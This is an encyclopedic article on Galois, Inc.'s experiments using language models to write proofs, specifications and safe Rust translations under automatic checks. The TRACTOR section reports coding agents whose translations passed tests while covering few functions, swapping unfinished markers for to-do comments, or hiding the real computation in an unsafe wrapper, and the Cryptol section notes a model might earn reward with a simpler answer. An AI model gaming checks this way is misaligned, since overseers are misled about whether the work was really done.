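# Galois, Inc.: research on large language models for code and proof generation

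## Galois's verification tools and the guess-and-check loop

Galois, Inc. is an American contract research firm that builds tools for proving software correct and applies them to its clients' code. Most of its work is for the US Department of Defense and its research agency, DARPA, and the rest is for other government bodies and some companies. Mike Dodds, a principal scientist there since 2017, is the main public voice of its work with language models. His *Proofs in the Wild* (Dodds, 2024) puts the staff at 110 and calls the firm an "R&D temp agency". The staff own the firm through a stock ownership plan, which the founder, John Launchbury, introduced in 2013 and which bought the last remaining shares in June 2023, according to Galois (2023).

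Since 2023, Galois researchers have published experiments with large language models, which are trained on text and code to generate more of both. The model writes a specification or part of a proof, or rewrites code, and in most of the experiments a formal tool then accepts or rejects the result. The value of such an experiment depends on the tool and the property it checks.

### Specifications, proofs and their price

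Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying what software should do and proving that the code, or implementation, meets that specification on every input. This proof is called verification. Galois' *formal methods* gives the example of a function in a nuclear reactor's monitoring software that takes a temperature and returns true if it is below 2200. A tester would try 2200 and a few values on either side. A verification engineer instead attaches a contract stating that the function returns true for every temperature below 2200 and false for every temperature of 2200 or more. A tool then tries to prove that the contract holds for every integer the function could receive.

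In that toy case the contract is hardly simpler than the code. Verification is more useful in real projects, where the specification can be a published algorithm and the code a version of it that years of optimisation have made almost unreadable. In *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography*, Dodds (2022) names two properties that commercial clients care about. Safety means that the code does not crash, misuse memory or otherwise do something the language leaves undefined. Functional correctness means that the code computes the same thing as a reference specification. In a cryptographic library, unsafe code might let an attacker write to memory and take over the machine, while incorrect code might encrypt data wrongly. Engineers can often prove safety without proving functional correctness.

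Either proof takes a lot of work. Experienced Galois engineers spent about nine person-months verifying two algorithms, AES-256-GCM and SHA-384, in LibCrypto, the cryptographic library of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Each optimisation in such code needs its own small theorem showing that the fast version is equivalent to the plain one, and a mature library has dozens or hundreds of layered optimisations. Solvers prove many of these theorems automatically, but a few hard ones take most of the work, and nobody can predict which. According to Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, the LibCrypto team first proved its theorems for fixed key sizes and then for any size. The two versions looked almost identical, but the second took nearly as much work as the first.

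The expense continues after the proof is finished, because any later change to the code can break it. Few people can do the work: Dodds's low-confidence guess is that US industry employs fewer than 1,000 engineers who concentrate on proof. Most of Galois's sales conversations therefore end without a project, because the client can get more from the same money by writing tests. Proof has been worth the money mainly in cryptographic libraries, operating system kernels, compilers and a few other components where one flaw does great damage and the intended behaviour is easy to state. Galois's *Specifications Don't Exist* describes verifying a huge compiler such as GCC as "merely expensive". The methods exist, since researchers have already verified a compiler, but no one has a reason to pay for applying them at that size.

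This was the situation when Galois began its experiments, but it is changing fast. Anthropic reports in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude has proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

### Solvers and theorem provers

Proof tools can be roughly divided by whether a person or the software finds the steps of a proof. An automatic solver finds them itself. It takes a formula in a restricted logic, typically one about fixed-width integers, arrays and true-or-false values, and searches for values that satisfy it. To prove that a function never gives a wrong answer, an engineer has the solver look for an input that produces one. If the solver establishes that no such input exists, the property holds. Any input it finds is a counterexample the engineer can work from. Because the logic is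 limited and the search becomes unmanageable as the system grows, the method suits small targets such as a single cipher or a processor's arithmetic unit.

An interactive theorem prover, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), can express nearly any mathematical statement. The engineer writes the proof step by step, and a small trusted core of the prover checks each step. People have used these tools to prove deep properties of whole operating system kernels, but this takes a great deal of work per line of code, and changing the system afterwards takes just as much.

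Solvers are the more predictable of the two kinds of tool, because what they can express is known in advance. But Dodds warns that they can be highly sensitive to minor changes in a formula, so a trivial edit to the code sometimes breaks a proof that used to work. In practice, engineers combine both. For Amazon's implementation of HMAC, a method of authenticating messages, Galois arranged the proof in four layers. The top layer, a Coq proof that HMAC's output is indistinguishable from randomness, took extensive manual effort. Solvers did nearly all the work at the bottom, where the proof covers the C code and changes are most frequent.

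### SAW and Cryptol

The tool for that bottom layer is the Software Analysis Workbench (SAW), which Galois has developed over roughly 20 years. An engineer gives it code compiled from C, Java or Rust, along with a specification and a script that directs the proof. SAW reports success or failure, and gives a counterexample for a failure where possible. Galois' *SAW* explains that the tool runs the code on symbols that stand for all possible inputs and unrolls the loops, which turns the function into one large formula for a solver. Unrolling works only when the number of iterations is bounded, as it usually is in cryptographic code.

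An example in Galois' manual *Verifying Code Using Symbolic Execution* shows what a specification has to contain. A C function takes pointers to two 32-bit integers, allocates memory for a third, stores the sum there and returns a pointer to it. The specification first describes the state before the call, with two separate blocks of memory holding unknown values x and y. It then gives the call and the required result, a newly allocated block that holds x + y and whose address the function returns. SAW reports that the proof succeeded, which covers all 2^64 pairs of input values. The proof does not cover a call that passes the same pointer twice, because the specification requires two separate blocks; that case needs its own specification. Similarly, the engineer must state a definite length for an array, and the result may not hold for other lengths.

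For larger programs, SAW can reuse a specification it has already proved instead of rerunning the function each time another function calls it. An engineer can also tell SAW to assume a specification without proof, for example when a library's source code is missing. Any proof that uses that specification then depends on the assumption being correct.

The other side of the comparison is a specification written in Cryptol, a language for describing cryptographic algorithms. Galois developed it for the US National Security Agency, according to Galois' *Cryptol, the language of cryptography, now available*. Engineers write the algorithm in something close to the notation of the official standard. The Cryptol website shows part of the hash function SHA-1 next to its Cryptol version. Both list four ranges of the step number t, each with a formula for combining three 32-bit words, so a reader can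 compare them line by line. Because the specification runs, engineers can test it against published examples and generate new test cases from it. They can then use SAW to prove that a fast C or Java implementation computes the same function.

Galois had already used machine learning to cut the labour in SAW proofs in a project called REVERSER. The project was part of PEARLS, a programme that DARPA (2021) announced that November to explore whether AI could generate and maintain proofs. SAW's solvers often fail on a formula until an engineer replaces expressions with equal but simpler ones, expands some definitions, and marks other terms as "uninterpreted", so that the solver treats them as black boxes. Choosing these operations could take many hundreds of hours. According to Galois' *REVERSER*, a tool named AutoSAW learned to choose them and worked on 94% of the proofs that the team tried,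 drawn from LibCrypto and from blst, a signature library for blockchains. Galois published that percentage without the number of proofs. The tool also had to learn from an initial proof written by a person, so it was more promising for extending and repairing proofs than for starting them. Galois' *One Weird Trick…* describes a test in which a hand-designed heuristic, without machine learning, reduced at least 100 hours of manual rewriting to one command and two minutes of computing.

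### Guess and check

A general-purpose language model doesn't need an initial proof to train on. In his May talk *LLMs are Useful for Small Problems*, Dodds (2024) explained how Galois had begun to use one. A script cuts the program into pieces that fit in a prompt and queries the model for a missing item, such as the amount of memory a function needs. The script extracts any answer from the reply, which may be badly formed or contain none, then puts the answer into the proof and runs the checker. It keeps the guess if the check passes and can query the model again if it fails. In some later versions of the loop, the script also sends the model the checker's error message with the new request.

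Dodds argued that many problems in formal methods have this shape, and gave four examples:

| The model guesses | The checker tests |
|---|---|
| Memory sizes for a SAW proof | Whether the sizes are correct |
| Types for the parts of a program | Whether the program passes the type checker |
| Loop invariants | Whether the proof is valid |
| A whole program to match a specification | Whether the program matches it |

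A loop invariant is a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats, such as "the total so far equals the sum of the items read so far". Proofs about loops that cannot be unrolled depend on invariants, which take insight to find but can be checked mechanically.

Because of that difference, users don't have to trust the author of an accepted answer. Dodds describes the guessing side of a proof tool as expensive, random and hard to audit, and the checking side as cheap, deterministic and easy to audit. This arrangement is older than language models. His diagram of traditional theorem proving labels the source of guesses "Proof Search by Miserable Graduate Students". A wrong guess wastes time, but a sound checker will not accept it as a proof.

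A successful check establishes only the property that the checker received. The same diagram puts the specification on the trusted side, next to the checker, and nothing in the loop tests whether the specification states the intended property. The four examples also differ in whether the model's guess becomes part of the theorem, which the table does not show. An invariant only helps complete the proof, so the theorem is the same whichever invariant the model proposed, but a memory size stays in the theorem as a precondition that callers must meet. For example, SAW can confirm that a function is safe when it receives an array of 11 elements, but that proof does not establish that the rest of the program always supplies 11.

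Proofs by people have the same limits. Dodds considers the specifications at the edge of the verified code the riskiest part of any proof, because they describe libraries and callers that nobody has verified. A proof may also assume that the compiler is correct and that the hardware leaks nothing. For LibCrypto, Galois listed 30 or 40 such caveats for the client. People tend to drop these caveats as they retell the result, until a publicity department announces that the system has no bugs. This warning is more pressing now that there are far more proofs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, says that AI has made formal verification mainstream, but still takes little confidence from hearing that someone has verified a system.

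### Which tasks suit the loop

In May 2024, Dodds thought there were almost no useful tools built on generative AI yet, and he recommended it only for small problems with five features. First, the result should be easy to check. Second, partial success should be useful, as when a model restores only some of the macros (reusable code fragments) that a translator has expanded. Third, the input should be messy but common, like ordinary C code, which is too irregular for a simple hand-written analysis but abundant in the models' training data. Fourth, the task should divide into small chunks. Fifth, each instance should be easy for a person, but there should be so many that doing them all is arduous. Galois also tried turning the prose standards for internet protocols into formal models, but those results are hard to check because experts may disagree about what the prose means.

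Of the five, small chunks and easy instances matter less now. They accommodated the limits of earlier models, and by Keles's account Claude has since written a billion lines of Rocq for a single project. Easy mechanical checking has become more important, because stronger models produce more output, and more persuasive output.

The talk also gave a rule of thumb that a model's capability in an area depends on how much public data exists for it. This was a problem for Galois because the web is full of C but very few SAW scripts are public, so a model that reads C fluently may be unable to write a valid line of the script that SAW needs. The same reasoning applies to Cryptol, a specialist language whose first fully public version dates only from 2014, according to Galois' *Cryptol*. In 2023, Dodds and his colleagues worked around this by asking the model for as little of the rare language as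 possible. They put a few worked examples in the prompt to fix the form of the answer, and left the model to reason about the C. By December 2024, Dodds saw a more direct remedy, which was to generate the missing data by having a model attempt proofs in bulk and then train on those the checker accepts.

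## Annotating and rewriting C code under an automatic check

### Memory sizes for SAW proofs

Adam Karvonen tested this workaround in August 2023, in Galois' *Applying GPT-4 to SAW Formal Verification*. He wanted to prove memory safety, the absence of errors such as reading past the end of an array or using memory after freeing it. SAW can search for these errors on its own, but usually needs preconditions on the function's inputs.

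His example, `idx_10`, is a C function whose only statement writes 10 into element 10 of an array. C numbers elements from zero, so the array needs at least 11 elements. Without a precondition, SAW reports an out-of-bounds write, because a caller could pass a shorter array. Once the script states that the array has 11 elements, SAW finds no error. The script, which Dodds later showed in his slides, is about ten lines long and was complete except for the array size, which GPT-4 had to fill in.

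To keep the gaps small, Karvonen used an experimental SAW feature that reduces a memory specification to a few choices. GPT-4 had to specify the range of a variable's values or the size of an array, whether that size was fixed or arbitrary, and whether the memory must already hold data when the call begins. Karvonen first wrote out rules for these choices but found it hard to make them unambiguous. Examples worked better, so his final prompt had an introduction and five toy functions with their correct preconditions, followed by the function that needed one. When SAW rejected an answer, a Python script sent GPT-4 the original prompt, its answer and SAW's error message. This repaired some of the failed proofs, although GPT-4's training data probably contained few SAW error messages.

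The result was a complete memory safety proof for a Salsa20 cipher implementation of about 150 lines of C. Karvonen went from the idea to a working prototype in less than 20 hours, and spent most of that time connecting SAW, a C parser and OpenAI's interface. He also tried Google's PaLM 2 for code and the top five open models on a public leaderboard, adjusting the prompt for each. Only GPT-4 proved every function safe. The comparison is now out of date, but it shows how recent the ability was. Karvonen wrote that with any other model he would have concluded that language models were unsuited to the task.

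SAW's proof covers every input that the precondition allows, so SAW rejects an array size that is too small but accepts one that is too large. If GPT-4 had answered 20 for `idx_10`, SAW would have accepted it, since writing element 10 of a 20-element array is safe. The theorem would then apply only to callers that supply 20 elements, although the function is also safe with 11. Dodds's slides accordingly describe the task as finding a "sufficient" size. An engineer who went on to verify the callers would discover the excess, because a caller with 11 elements would not meet the precondition. A script could also lower the size until SAW reported an error, but Karvonen describes no such step.

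### Restoring macros in translated Rust

Karvonen's next experiment gave GPT-4 more freedom by having it rewrite working code. The code came from C2Rust, a translator that Galois develops with the company Immunant. Rust is used for the same kinds of programs as C, but its compiler rejects code that could misuse memory unless the programmer marks that code "unsafe". C2Rust produces Rust that behaves like the original C but is unsafe and hard to read. Galois' *C2Rust* describes the usual practice as running the tool and then having a team of experts finish the migration.

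Some of that manual work consists of restoring macros. C2Rust works on the program after the C preprocessor has replaced each macro's name with its code, so the names disappear and the same code turns up again and again. In one case, a 4,000-line C program became 24,000 lines of Rust. Galois' *Using GPT-4 to Assist in C to Rust Translation* (September 2023) illustrates the problem with a macro called `SQUARE_OF_DECREMENTED`, which subtracts one from a number and squares the result. A C function that returns `SQUARE_OF_DECREMENTED(y)` comes out of C2Rust as

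`(y - 1 as libc::c_int) * (y - 1 as libc::c_int)`

where each `as libc::c_int` converts a value to C's integer type. GPT-4 had to write an equivalent Rust macro and then put a call to it back into the function.

To check each change, Karvonen compiled the code from before and after it into the Rust compiler's high-level intermediate representation (HIR), in which macros are already expanded. His program accepted a change only if the two HIR outputs were identical. The rest of the compiler then receives the same program, so an accepted change cannot alter what the code does. The check does not cover C2Rust's translation from C or make unsafe code safe.

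Karvonen ran the tool on one large file from rav1d, a video decoder that began as a C2Rust translation. The file had grown from 953 lines of C to 4,303 lines of Rust. The C version used 20 macros in 85 places, and the longest macro was 45 lines long. GPT-4 wrote Rust versions of all 20 and inserted 46 of the 60 uses that the program could check, which made the file 1,600 lines shorter. The other 25 uses got no automatic feedback, mainly because some macros relied on a Rust library that required steps Karvonen had not automated before the compiler would produce the intermediate form.

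Galois estimated that GPT-4 had automated about 80% of the task, but said this was hard to quantify. The estimate fits the part of the file where the check worked. If each macro and each use counts as one item, GPT-4 completed 66 of the 80 checkable items, or 83%. If all 85 uses are included, it completed 66 of 105, or 63%. Galois gave creation extra weight because it was the harder and slower half of the work, which favours a higher figure. Karvonen's manual preparation for that step favours a lower one. For each macro, he took a function that used it and deleted the unrelated lines, though he thought GPT-4 could have done this too.

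The first prompts succeeded in only about 20% of cases. After about six main revisions to each prompt, the success rate rose to 100% for creation and 75% for insertion. Karvonen gave the model better examples with worked reasoning, supplied more context from the surrounding code, and broke the task into smaller steps. He advised against searching for a single lucky word. The final percentages come from the same file he used to revise the prompts, so some of the gain may not carry over to other code.

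In most of the remaining failures, Karvonen found that the rejected code was valid and about 90% of the way to a match. Some macros contained up to 60 type conversions in a single use, nested several parentheses deep, and GPT-4 could not reproduce them all exactly. In the small example, a macro that left out `as libc::c_int` would compute the same answer for `y`, and a Rust programmer would probably prefer it, but the check would reject it because its HIR would differ. Exact matching therefore made the tool reject some correct rewrites and preserve ugly code in those it accepted. Karvonen proposed fixing this with a checker that proves two pieces of code equivalent, for which Galois already had SAW and a related tool, Crux.

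He also compared GPT-4 with other models of the time, including Claude 2, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and found that it performed far better. Each model had up to 15 attempts at a macro and stopped at its first success, so luck played some part. GPT-4 also had the advantage of several hours of prompt tuning, compared with an hour at most for the others. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 could not attempt the insertion step because many functions exceeded their 4,000-token input limit.

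### Working out how C code uses memory

Restoring macros makes translated Rust easier to read, but making it safe requires facts missing from the C source code, such as whether a pointer may be null (point to nothing). Rust's ordinary reference type cannot be null, so a translator that wrongly rules out null can introduce undefined behaviour when outside code calls the translated function. Wrongly allowing null only makes the code clumsier.

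Galois' *Function Argument Nullability Using an LLM* reports an attempt to use GPT-4o, without a checker, to determine whether function arguments can be null. The researchers ran the model on the web server lighttpd, which cost over $100, and compared its answers with those of their existing rule-based analysis tool. They inspected 14 of the disagreements. In the eight where only GPT-4o allowed null, it was right twice, and it sometimes reported that a function never used a pointer that the function plainly did use. In the six where only GPT-4o ruled null out, it was right every time. These are the answers that could do damage if wrong, and six are too few to rely on, because a model that was wrong 30% of the time would still get six in a row right about 12% of the time. Galois concluded that such answers were usable only where some other mechanism could check them or where errors did no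 harm.

Twain Byrnes, an intern at Galois in the summer of 2025, added a check. Galois' *Escaping Isla Nublar* describes the resulting tool, CNnotator, which writes annotations in CN, a specification language for C. A CN annotation states which memory a function must own when it starts and which it gives back when it returns. Safe Rust requires similar information, so Byrnes expected annotated C programs to be much easier to translate into Rust.

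CNnotator picks a function that handles memory and prompts a model for an annotation. It tests the annotation with CN, then either has the model revise it or moves on to another function. Models are not proficient in CN, so the prompt includes rules that Byrnes adapted from the CN tutorial. It also includes the whole C project, because the memory that one function needs often depends on what another has done.

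The loop can fail for three different reasons:

- The function is safe, but CN cannot express why.
- A valid annotation exists, but the model does not find it.
- The function has a bug, such as freeing the same memory twice, so no annotation could make it safe.

A failed test alone does not distinguish these. CNnotator tries to identify the buggy functions, and for each one it leaves a comment in the code and records its reasoning in a separate file for the programmer. This diagnosis could be as useful as an annotation, but Galois does not report how often it was right.

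Byrnes tested the tool on 31 functions that could be annotated. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 succeeded on 28 at the first attempt and on 30 within three attempts. The older GPT-4o succeeded on 65% at the first attempt. Some of the functions came from existing code, and Byrnes, Claude Sonnet and o3 wrote the rest. Functions that a model writes for a test may be tidier than the code in an old C project, so the success rates could be lower in real use.

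Success here also means less than in the SAW experiment. CN can prove that an annotation holds for every permitted input, but Byrnes used its property-based testing mode, which builds memory states that satisfy the precondition, runs the function on them and checks at each stage that it handles memory correctly. A function that fails only for one unusual array length could pass if no test used that length. Byrnes avoided proof because it would have required the model to write loop invariants and other annotations inside the function body. *Escaping Isla Nublar* says that code with annotations CN approves cannot cause memory errors. That would be true if CN had proved the annotations, but the 30 it accepted had only passed tests. An annotation can also require more memory than the function needs and still pass, just as an oversized array would with SAW.

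The results give a hint about the value of retrying. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of success within k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts were independent and p were 28/31 (about 90%), three attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time. The chance of any failure among 31 functions would then be about 3%, but o3 had one. CNnotator's retries could also build on earlier attempts, which should have made them more likely to succeed than independent ones. The likely explanation is that functions differ in difficulty, so another attempt at a hard one is less likely to succeed than the average suggests.

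This is weak evidence because it depends on one function. The true first-try rate could also have been below 90%. At 80%, which is compatible with 28 successes in 31, the chance that at least one function fails three times rises to 22%. For GPT-4o, the formula gives a 96% success rate within three attempts, but Galois published only the first-try figure.

### Translation to safe Rust under TRACTOR

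Galois is now working on the whole translation as one of six teams in TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), a DARPA programme that began in June 2025. Galois's partners are Immunant, the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Pennsylvania. Before turning to language models, the C2Rust developers tried to make its output safe with program analysis and fixed rewriting rules. *Translating C to Rust* (Larsen, 2025) reports that this made one module of lighttpd fully safe and another partly safe, but converted little of the program as a whole. C has too many unusual idioms for anyone to write a rule for each.

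The team's new translator, CRISP, first uses C2Rust or a related tool, Hayroll, to produce unsafe Rust that should behave like the original. According to Galois' *TRACTOR CRISP*, a language model then rewrites the unsafe parts, and CRISP accepts a rewrite only if the program builds and passes its tests. If either check fails, the model tries to repair the code. This repeats until no unsafe code is left to convert. Existing C programs must still be able to call translated libraries, so CRISP splits each function they can call into a small unsafe wrapper and a separate function that the model can make safe.

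The two conditions for acceptance give different guarantees. Rust's compiler rules out memory errors in safe code for every input, which is stronger than anything CNnotator's tests could establish. Only the tests check whether the program still does the same job. In *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026), another TRACTOR team, at Intel, used a model to translate about 112,000 lines of C from an example program for the version control system Git. The result compiled with no unsafe code, but several commands crashed as soon as they ran. The researchers had deliberately left the existing tests out of the translation. With eight hours of work and about $6.50 in model costs, a developer got one of those commands, `git blame`, to match the original exactly on Git's own repository.

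Tests help only if they exercise the translated code. In *ORBIT*, Farrukh, Palit and colleagues (2026) found that a coding agent without a supporting framework produced translations that built and passed their tests, yet covered only 64.4% of the functions and 3.0% of the test cases. Some agents replaced the marker for an unfinished function with a to-do comment. In *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026) describe a subtler case from one unnamed team. The translation contained a safe function and an unsafe wrapper, but the wrapper never called the safe function and performed the whole computation itself.

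Galois's answer is a second tool, CLEAR, which compares the behaviour of the C and Rust versions using a formal model of LLVM, the compiler framework they share. Galois's *CRISP & CLEAR* page calls it a testing tool and also says that it formally verifies that the two versions are equivalent. The method it describes is cross-checking execution traces, which on its own would cover only the executions CLEAR examines.

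Equivalence is also hard to define. In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (2026), Dan Wallach, the DARPA programme manager, gives the example of a C program that greets the user by name and misbehaves if no name is supplied. He shows that C2Rust preserves this bug, while a good hand translation substitutes an empty name, which makes the program better but not equivalent to the original.

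Galois has published no success rates for CRISP or CLEAR. MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the TRACTOR teams and posts the results separately from the benchmark report by Okhravi and colleagues. Wallach said in his 2026 talk that it was too early to call any team a winner or a loser. Intel has published its own figures for the programme's second set of 80 test projects, each with 150 to 3,000 lines of code. With test feedback during translation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced versions of 75 projects that passed every test, and GPT-5.4 did so for 70. These figures suggest that the general approach works on small programs, but they don't measure Galois's system.

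### Parsers written by agents

Galois has published even less about a related project in which AI agents write parsers, the parts of a program that turn incoming files or network messages into usable data. Parsers handle untrusted input, so attackers often look for flaws in them. Galois' *AI + formal methods* says in one sentence that agents use the firm's technology to generate custom, memory-safe parsers that are "correct-by-construction", but it gives no measurements and doesn't describe the method.

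The technology may be DaeDaLus, Galois's language for describing data formats. Galois' *DaeDaLus* explains that an engineer writes a precise description of a format, and a compiler generates the parser from it in a conventional language such as C++. If an agent wrote the description instead, the compiler could still prevent memory errors in the parser. But if the agent misunderstood the format, the parser would accept the wrong files, and the compiler couldn't detect the mistake because it would have nothing to compare the description with.

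## Writing formal specifications with language models

An agent that describes a file format in DaeDaLus is writing a specification, and the guess-and-check loop works poorly for this task. A tool can check that a specification parses, that its types agree and that its requirements don't contradict each other, but it can't check that the specification describes what people want. Microsoft Research (2026) calls this the central bottleneck in making AI-written code reliable, because only the user can judge whether a specification is correct.

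Suppose a model specifies a sorting function by requiring only that the array's elements be in ascending order after the call. A verifier would accept a function that overwrites the whole array with zeros as well as one that sorts it. The specification should also require the output to contain the same elements as the input, but a tool given only the code and the specification cannot detect that this requirement is missing.

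### An assistant that offers choices

Galois' *Generative AI for Specifications* proposes an assistant that drafts specifications using feedback from a human designer. The designer supplies any available material, such as requirements documents, source code, a draft specification and instructions to the tool. A prompt-construction engine may first check for conflicts between the draft and the code, then turns the material into one or more prompts. A generative model, either general-purpose like GPT-4 or tuned to the field, writes several candidate specifications. An evaluation engine checks the candidates, for example for consistency with each other, and can prompt the model again for better ones. An interface then presents the designer with a choice of changes or with questions in plain English, and the designer's answers are used in the next round.

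For example, the designer might want to sort customer records by date. One candidate specification keeps records with the same date in their original order, and another allows any order. Both are consistent, so the evaluation engine has no basis for rejecting either. The interface could prompt the designer to say whether the order of same-day records matters, which is much easier than judging whether a page of formulas is correct.

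The assistant still depends on the designer having an answer to its questions. In *Specifications Don't Exist*, which Galois published in June 2025, Dodds writes that when he asks clients whether a specification should allow some behaviour, they have typically never thought about that situation and soon want to know how long the questions will take. An assistant that generates good questions faster would run into the same difficulty. Galois expected a similar problem, and its list of challenges included making every exchange bring the specification closer to completion.

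The proposal came before any prototype, but Galois staff have since tried parts of the idea. In *Generative AI for Rigorous Digital Engineering*, Kiniry (2024) reports using language models to design a family of small programming languages. In a few days he had the requirements, a model of the subject area, the grammars and the front end of the tools. He could recognise a wrong draft because he was designing the languages himself, an advantage that an engineer specifying another team's old system lacks. The same work also describes an assistant called RDE Wingman, which the Galois team has used to turn English requirements into a test bench.

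### Internet protocol documents

Another series of experiments started from published documents instead of a designer's answers. Engineers define internet protocols in Requests for Comments (RFCs), which mix English with pseudocode, formulas and diagrams drawn in text characters. With a formal model of an RFC, they could test implementations and prove properties of the protocol. Max von Hippel tried about 20 ways of getting a language model to write such a formal model, and Dodds summarised the results in May 2024. *Small, Reliable Ways to Use LLMs*, by Woods and Dodds, gives the number of experiments as 17.

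In one trial, a language model received an image of a made-up protocol diagram and had to describe the protocol in ACL2, a theorem prover with its own programming language. Its answer was nearly correct but needed human help, and it had particular trouble with diagonal arrows. It was much better at debugging protocols in ACL2, where its suggested fixes resolved mistakes. The models did worst on packet diagrams, which show how many bits each field of a message occupies. Von Hippel supplied one from RFC 9260 and asked for a description in Protobuf, a language for defining data structures. The models misread the diagram, could not count bits consistently and often produced invalid code.

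These results come from the models of winter 2023, but Dodds attributed the loop's poor fit only partly to them. Even where experts agree on what an RFC means, deployed systems may not follow it, so there is no agreed answer to check against and a person has to judge each attempt. The parts of an RFC also depend on each other, which makes the task hard to divide.

Newer models handle the length and the dependencies much better. *RFC2TLA+* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to convert 14 RFCs, the longest 746,000 characters, into TLA+, a language for modelling how systems change step by step. GPT-5.1 lists the protocol's states, then the transitions between them, then properties that must always hold, such as a mail server granting access only after the user has logged in. At every step, a validator rejects obvious errors such as a transition to an undeclared state. Finally, a model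 checker explores the states the protocol can reach, within set limits, and looks for deadlocks and violated properties.

The researchers compared the results with hand-made models of the same protocols. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of extracted items that match the hand-made model) with recall (the share of items in the hand-made model that the tool found). The average F1 was 0.97 for states but 0.61 for transitions, where recall was 0.84 and precision was 0.49.

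Some of the low precision comes from errors in the hand-made models. The one for NNTP, a protocol for reading newsgroups, has 16 transitions and forces commands into a fixed sequence, although the RFC lets clients send them in any order. GPT-5.1 produced 201 transitions, many of which were correct but missing from the hand-made model. The hand-made model of TCP omits a transition that the TCP RFC explicitly describes. The precision score alone therefore doesn't measure how many of GPT-5.1's unmatched transitions were wrong.

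The model checker doesn't resolve this, because it can test a model only against the properties it is given. When Ding and colleagues planted faults in the RFCs, their tool found them in 69 of 84 runs. In some of the other runs, GPT-5.1 had left the faulty passage out of its model. The same language model also derives both the transitions and the properties from the same text, so a misunderstanding that affected both could go unnoticed. The test didn't include packet diagrams, von Hippel's worst case.

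Galois's list of current projects includes using AI to translate documentation, policies and vulnerability reports into formal specifications for verifying networks.

### Training a model to write Cryptol

In a rare language such as Cryptol, a model often writes code that the compiler rejects. In 2026, Galois used these rejections as feedback to train a model in a project called enhanced Formal Methods with Reinforcement Learning (eFMRL). Galois' *Advancing Cryptographic Verification with AI* gives a research fellow's account of the project. Galois wanted a model small enough to run locally, since some potential users work on isolated networks and cannot use a large commercial one.

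The team built a dataset from the few public Cryptol examples and Galois's internal repositories. It covered writing Cryptol from scratch and repairing broken specifications. For the repair task, the fellow wrote a Python script that damaged valid specifications by changing the syntax or removing essential parts. The main experiments used Google's Gemma 4 26B, which has public weights. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B trained too slowly for the length of the fellowship.

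In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score and changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Here the score depended on whether the Cryptol compiler accepted the code, so nobody had to grade the answers.

A score is more useful when there is something to compare it with. Some methods train a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer should do. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), avoids this by having the model answer each prompt several times and comparing the answers with each other. If answer *i* receives reward r_i, its advantage is

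A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation come from that group of answers. Suppose the compiler accepts the first and last of four answers, and the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes the two valid answers more likely and the two invalid ones less likely.

If the compiler accepts only one answer in four, that answer's advantage rises to about 1.7, and each failure gets about −0.6. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains this known bias of the method, in which dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. If all four answers pass or all four fail, their scores all equal the mean and the model learns nothing from them. The fellow set the temperature, which controls the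 randomness of the answers, to 0.8 for training and 0.2 for evaluation. More varied answers make a group more likely to contain both successes and failures.

Memory was the other constraint. The project's machine had 128 GB, and the model took up 60 GB, while conventional reinforcement learning loads several copies. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, had introduced a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains only a correction, so that the model uses

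W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With B at 4,096 by 8 and A at 8 by 4,096, there are only 65,536 numbers to train, 256 times fewer. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at first, and engineers can add BA to W permanently once training is over. This reduced the memory needed for training to about 70 GB.

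The fellow also wrote two system prompts explaining Cryptol syntax, one of about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) and one of about 1,000. Training with each prompt took 600 steps, or roughly 50 hours.

| Gemma 4 26B | Valid Cryptol, overall |
|---|---|
| Untrained, no prompt | 44% |
| Untrained, with either prompt | 65–66% |
| Trained with the short prompt | 78% |
| Trained with the long prompt | 86% |

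Before training, the long prompt was hardly better than the short one, but after training it was eight points better. On the repair task, success rose from 71% for the untrained model to 97% for the model trained with the long prompt. Galois doesn't say whether the untrained model had a prompt when it scored 71%, so the prompt may account for some of that gain.

Galois does not report separately how often the model wrote valid Cryptol from scratch. The rate must be below the overall 86%, which also includes repair tasks, where the model succeeded 97% of the time. It would be 75% if the two tasks were equally common in the evaluation, or 64% if two-thirds of the tasks were repairs.

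The 97% figure also applies to errors introduced by a script. A missing bracket or deleted line leaves most of a correct specification in place, but a model that misunderstands Cryptol's type system may build a whole specification around that mistake. Galois plans to test whether the model can fix its own broken code, which would better show its practical usefulness. It also plans to try the training on other languages, including DaeDaLus and Lean.

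Even perfect scores on both tasks would show only that the model writes valid Cryptol. If a model swapped two of the formulas in the hash function SHA-1, for instance, the types would still agree and the compiler would accept a specification of the wrong function. A model might also earn the reward by writing something simpler than the task required. Cryptol specifications can be executed, so a stricter reward could compare their output with published test values, but Galois describes only the compiler check.

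### Systems without an agreed specification

SHA-1 has test values because a standards body defined the algorithm exactly. Dodds argues in *Specifications Don't Exist* that most software has no such definition, and that in many cases nobody could write a precise and coherent one.

By his account, the most useful specifications tend to use fairly simple mathematics, describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and the outside world, and change little when the system does. People or tools can usually understand the system by reasoning about its specification instead, and designers and users tend to agree that the system should match it. Specifications for compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (minimal operating system cores) fit this description.

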